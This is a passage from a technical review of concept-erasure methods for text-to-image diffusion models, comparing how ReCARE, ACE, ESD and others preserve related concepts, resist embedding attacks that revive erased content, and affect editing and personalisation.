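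ReCARE identifies the things that appear alongside the erased concept in training pictures and protects them. It uses CLIP to find the words that best match each picture and takes the most frequent as candidates. It groups these into clusters, then discards the cluster closest to the erased concept and the one farthest from it. After a finer check within the remaining clusters, a retention loss trains the model to keep its original predictions for the words that are left.

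The comparison with STEREO is good evidence for this approach because ReCARE uses STEREO's search for embeddings that revive the concept. ReCARE kept people in its pictures and also resisted the embedding attack CCE better, which succeeded 11.1 percent of the time against ReCARE and 19.6 percent against STEREO. The choice of which words to protect also matters, since protecting every candidate, including words such as "naked", raised CCE's success rate to 27.1 percent and lowered the CARE score to 0.88.

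Methods that train on images rely more often on matched pairs, as DUO and VisualErase do. Kim, Cha and colleagues discard pairs whose images differ too much in structure. They also limit how far training can rotate the weights, because larger rotations tended to come with greater changes to the layout of generated images. The reasoning behind pairs is sound, but the CARE comparison included neither DUO nor VisualErase.

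### Every prompt uses the unconditional prediction

Guidance magnifies errors in the unconditional prediction, so a defence that retrains this prediction can damage any image. The usual remedy is a retention loss that includes the empty prompt. In the ablation by Xiang and colleagues, this loss undid most of the rise in FID. That is convincing evidence that the remedy works, because the damage was widespread and FID detects damage of that kind.

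ACE instead corrects its target for features that the concept shares with related ones. Wang and colleagues found that this correction reduced the visible change in pictures of other characters, measured by LPIPS, from 0.337 to 0.196. When the erased concept was a painter, the full method changed pictures in other artists' styles by 0.126, compared with 0.241 for ESD and 0.051 for RECE. ACE protected all of these other characters and artists during training, so it may change pictures of unprotected concepts more.

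### Concepts share visual features

After erasing Pikachu, Moon and colleagues prompted each model for bananas and lemons, which are also yellow. The original model drew bananas in 80 percent of images and lemons in 90 percent. These rates fell to 20 and 30 percent with ESD, 10 percent for both with Receler, and 40 and 50 percent with MACE, which also drew some bananas in the wrong colour. Each rate comes from only ten images, but losses this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Co-Erasing's low scores on the MCP test by Li, Xiong and colleagues suggest that training on pictures may make the problem worse.

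The usual remedy is to add related concepts to the retention set, but this can bring back the erased concept. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat", protecting unrelated things such as houses and boats did not prevent distortions in related animals. Protecting tigers and panthers helped, though the images remained worse than before erasure. As they protected more of these animals, cats gradually reappeared. This is what we would expect if the model draws cats and tigers with some of the same features, since preserving its ability to draw tigers would also preserve some of the features it uses for cats. The evidence consists of example pictures, so it doesn't show how many related concepts a developer can safely protect.

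Erasing a concept together with its paraphrases improved the distortion score for related objects from 71.9 to 78.3, whereas adding unrelated concepts instead gave a score of 71.4. Perhaps training damages images of related objects less when the target is better defined.

### Editing, reconstruction and personalisation

People also use image inputs for ordinary tasks, such as retouching a photograph or putting their own dog in a new scene. A defence against recovering erased concepts through image inputs could easily interfere with these tasks, and few researchers have measured whether it does.

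The most direct figures come from Wang and colleagues, who edited pictures of nine other characters after erasing one. With the LEDITS++ editor, ACE changed these pictures by 0.070 on LPIPS, close to the original generator's 0.063, so it seems to leave ordinary editing mostly intact. ESD changed them by 0.041 and AdvUnlearn hardly at all. A user who asked AdvUnlearn's model to add sunglasses to Hello Kitty would get back almost the same picture. The paper's CLIP scores don't reflect this failure because they measure how well the result matches the character's name, not whether the sunglasses were added.

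The tests of PIU and the FARE encoder in the previous section also used harmless input pictures, and found some loss of fidelity with both. Tests of VisualErase, DUO, CePU, Co-Erasing, TICoE, AVCE, ReCARE and the methods that search for starting noise measured side effects with text prompts, and their results include no figures for editing or reconstructing an unrelated picture.

It is especially important to test personalisation in methods that train against learned embeddings, such as STEREO and ReCARE. The CCE attack fits an embedding to a few pictures, which is also a standard way to teach a generator a new subject, such as someone's dog. Lu and colleagues fit another concept in both the original and the edited model, generate images from the same 100 seeds, and measure how far each set is from the intended concept in CLIP's feature space. Running the same comparison on subjects the model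 has never seen would show whether the defence blocks new concepts along with the erased one.

Inversion with the same model is too easy a test of reconstruction. A better test would add noise to an unrelated picture, denoise it with an empty prompt in both the original and erased models, and compare the results. For VisualErase with Van Gogh erased, Monet's paintings are the first to try, because the retention loss protects only the realistic counterparts.
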